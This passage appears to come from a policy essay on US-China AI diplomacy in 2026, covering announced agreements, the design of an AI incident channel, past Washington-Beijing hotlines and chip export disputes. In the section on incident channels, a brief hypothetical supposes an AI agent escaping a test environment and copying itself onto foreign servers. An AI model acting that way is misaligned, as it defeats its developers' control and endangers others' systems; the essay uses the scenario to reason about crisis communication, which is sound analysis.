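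On 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That dialogue would be a natural place to discuss false alarms in warning systems, but the four-point text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. Officials may count the presidents' conversation, or talks between their staff in Shenzhen, as the exchange. Neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's account on his return describes a session of the dialogue or a resulting text. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

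| Subject | Who has announced or described it | How far it has gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of nuclear use | Both governments, November 2024 | Agreed, with no means of checking |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, September 2026 | Agreed; one round held in the trade talks |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September 2026 | Agreed in principle; "incident" undefined |
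| Memorandum on military crises | China, on behalf of both militaries, September 2026 | Promised |
| Protocol against terrorist use | Bessent, May 2026 | Announced, without published terms |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, November 2026 | Expected |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, November 2026 | Undefined |
| Humans in major military actions | Bessent, November 2026 | Described as agreed, without a published text |

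### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's test environment and starts copying itself onto American servers. Officials in Beijing must decide whether this is an incident, whether it is serious enough to report, whom to call and what to say. They may have only hours to decide, and may not yet know what went wrong.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Officers had a fairly good idea of what such an event would look like. The term "AI incident" is much vaguer and could cover a malfunction, the theft of a model, a criminal's use of one or a drone's mistaken shot.

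The American proposal would limit alerts to national security threats, which leaves out most everyday failures. But each government would decide for itself what counts as such a threat. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American hospitals, Washington might see a national security threat and expect a warning, while Beijing might see a crime by unknown people who had downloaded the model.

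Standards work could help here without the two governments having to settle their political disputes. Engineers already distinguish between faults under normal conditions, failures under attack, and cases where a system does exactly what a malicious user asks. The governments could list which of these they would report. Bucknall and colleagues include a common definition of an AI incident among the protocols they consider low-risk.

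The governments also need a threshold for reporting events, and any threshold involves a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten events a year endanger the other country and another 1,000 look similar at first. A loose threshold might flag nine of the dangerous events and 100 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 12 would concern a real danger. A strict threshold might flag six dangerous events and ten harmless ones. More than a third of the alerts would then concern real dangers, but four dangerous events would go unreported.

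Rescue services accept a much higher rate of false alarms from distress beacons, but a false alert that wakes a head of state does more harm than a wasted rescue flight, and officials who receive too many alerts will stop taking them seriously. The governments could use two thresholds, a low one for messages between technical offices and a high one for messages to leaders.

Choosing the contacts is difficult. Bessent pressed for the channel, but the Treasury does not test AI models or command warships. Engineers at the company that built a runaway agent would probably be the first to know about it. They would have to tell their government, which would have to tell the other government, which would have to find whoever could shut down the affected servers. The planned military memorandum adds another possible line, so officials need to know in advance whether to use the AI channel or the military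 one if, for example, an autonomous vessel rams a patrol boat.

A government that is told an incident was a malfunction has no reason to believe it without evidence, such as the system's version, the time of the first error, the task the system was carrying out and the steps taken to stop it. A shared form for recording failures would make such messages quicker to write and easier to check, though it would not ensure that they were honest.

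Governments will also have reasons to stay silent. A government that warns its rival that an agent has broken into a power station's software also reveals that the software has a weakness. Admitting fault may bring blame or demands for compensation. The 1971 agreement worked in a case where silence could have been fatal for both sides, whereas many AI incidents would harm only one.

### Earlier hotlines between Washington and Beijing

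The American press has compared the AI channel with the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That link, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, used teleprinters rather than a telephone because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. Operators sent test messages around the clock so they would notice at once if it failed.

Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a poorer record. The two governments agreed on one between their leaders in 1998, but when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. The defence ministries agreed on their own hotline in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US Defense Secretary asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister and Beijing refused.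 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that when Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

The equipment worked well enough in these cases. Chinese officials may lack the authority to speak before their leaders settle on a position, and a minister who answers too early takes a personal risk. Beijing has also used military contact as a bargaining tool. It cancelled several military talks in protest after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Chinese officers have long suspected that crisis links mainly make it safer for American forces to operate close to China.

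This last suspicion might apply less to AI than to American patrols in the South China Sea. If a Chinese AI agent were loose on American servers, Beijing could want a quick answer as badly as Washington. But the same officials would have to pick up the telephone, and a real AI incident could easily coincide with a crisis over Taiwan.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the US and Chinese governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. The two governments tried something similar in 2015, when they agreed on a hotline for cybercrime and planned a joint exercise with invented scenarios. A successor dialogue met in October 2017 and then lapsed. For AI, officials could exchange a test message every week and rehearse a few cases each year, including one in which neither side knows whether it is dealing with an accident or an attack.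 Sharing regular reports of minor civilian AI failures would give them more practice, if the governments could agree to do so.

### Cooperation in the middle of a technology dispute

In September, while officials were preparing the dialogue, American accusations that Chinese firms had copied US models added to the tension. One way to copy a model is to train another model on a large number of its answers, and testers collect such answers too. An American company that suspects a Chinese laboratory of copying has good reason to refuse it the access needed for joint tests. Comparing test methods avoids this problem because neither side needs access to the other's models.

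On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. After the summit, Bessent defended a strict policy on chips. He said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks, was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He also insisted that the understanding on military AI was unrelated to competition.

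These positions are compatible, but together they leave little room for technical help. A government that relies on its lead for safety will hesitate to share anything that might narrow that lead. It can still promise to keep humans in charge of weapons, because it can do so without sharing technology.

The presidents met and discussed AI despite the chip restrictions and spying allegations around the American chipmaker Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry called groundless. This is weak evidence that the talks can survive a dispute, because both leaders also wanted to discuss tariffs and farm exports, and China wanted the summit it was hosting to go well. The Geneva talks lacked these other incentives, and neither government announced a second round.

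After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump again rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

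The ambitious version of the reliability proposal depends on technical talks gradually leading to wider agreement. Hoffmann predicted in 1966 that governments would notice such a process and resist it, and Kratsios has already announced resistance, before the process has begun. Supporters who present test standards as a first step towards governing AI may therefore make them harder for this administration to accept. A standard that each country may adopt or ignore has better prospects. In June, the administration backed the UN driving rules under an agreement that leaves American law unchanged.

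### The order of events

Under the reliability proposal, technical work would come first and talks on crises and weapons would follow. In the official record, that order is mostly reversed. The presidents agreed on nuclear weapons in 2024 and on an incident channel in September 2026, and they reportedly reached an understanding on military action that November. Testing has come up only as an expectation that one side expressed in a speech.

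Engineers from both countries had been writing standards together for years, and scientists had met repeatedly in track II dialogues. This contact may have made official talks easier, but no published account credits it with producing the incident channel. The officials who negotiated the channel came from the trade talks, not from standards committees or the UN vehicle forum.

The connection to trade gives the thesis some unexpected support. Trade is traditionally considered low politics, but negotiators who met to discuss tariffs ended up discussing AI and national security. This looks a little like spillover, though the presidents were also directing the agenda. The AI dialogue is also tied to how the trade talks go, and it could lose the meetings where it has taken place if the truce expires in January without a replacement.

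George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, also raised the idea of starting small, but with farm trade rather than AI. He said the two sides might pick "something relatively easy" to show results and build trust, and he named AI among the contentious subjects, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Leaders can approve a sentence about human control in an hour, whereas a test standard takes engineers years and may impose costs on companies. High politics can therefore move faster than low politics as long as it produces only declarations. Putting those declarations into practice will require technical detail. An incident channel needs definitions and a form for reporting failures, and a rule about human involvement needs a test of whether a tired officer can catch a machine's mistake.

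Among earlier rivals, a scare often persuaded leaders that they needed an arrangement, and specialists then worked out how it should operate. The Moscow hotline, the rules for warships and the nuclear operators' reviews all came about this way.
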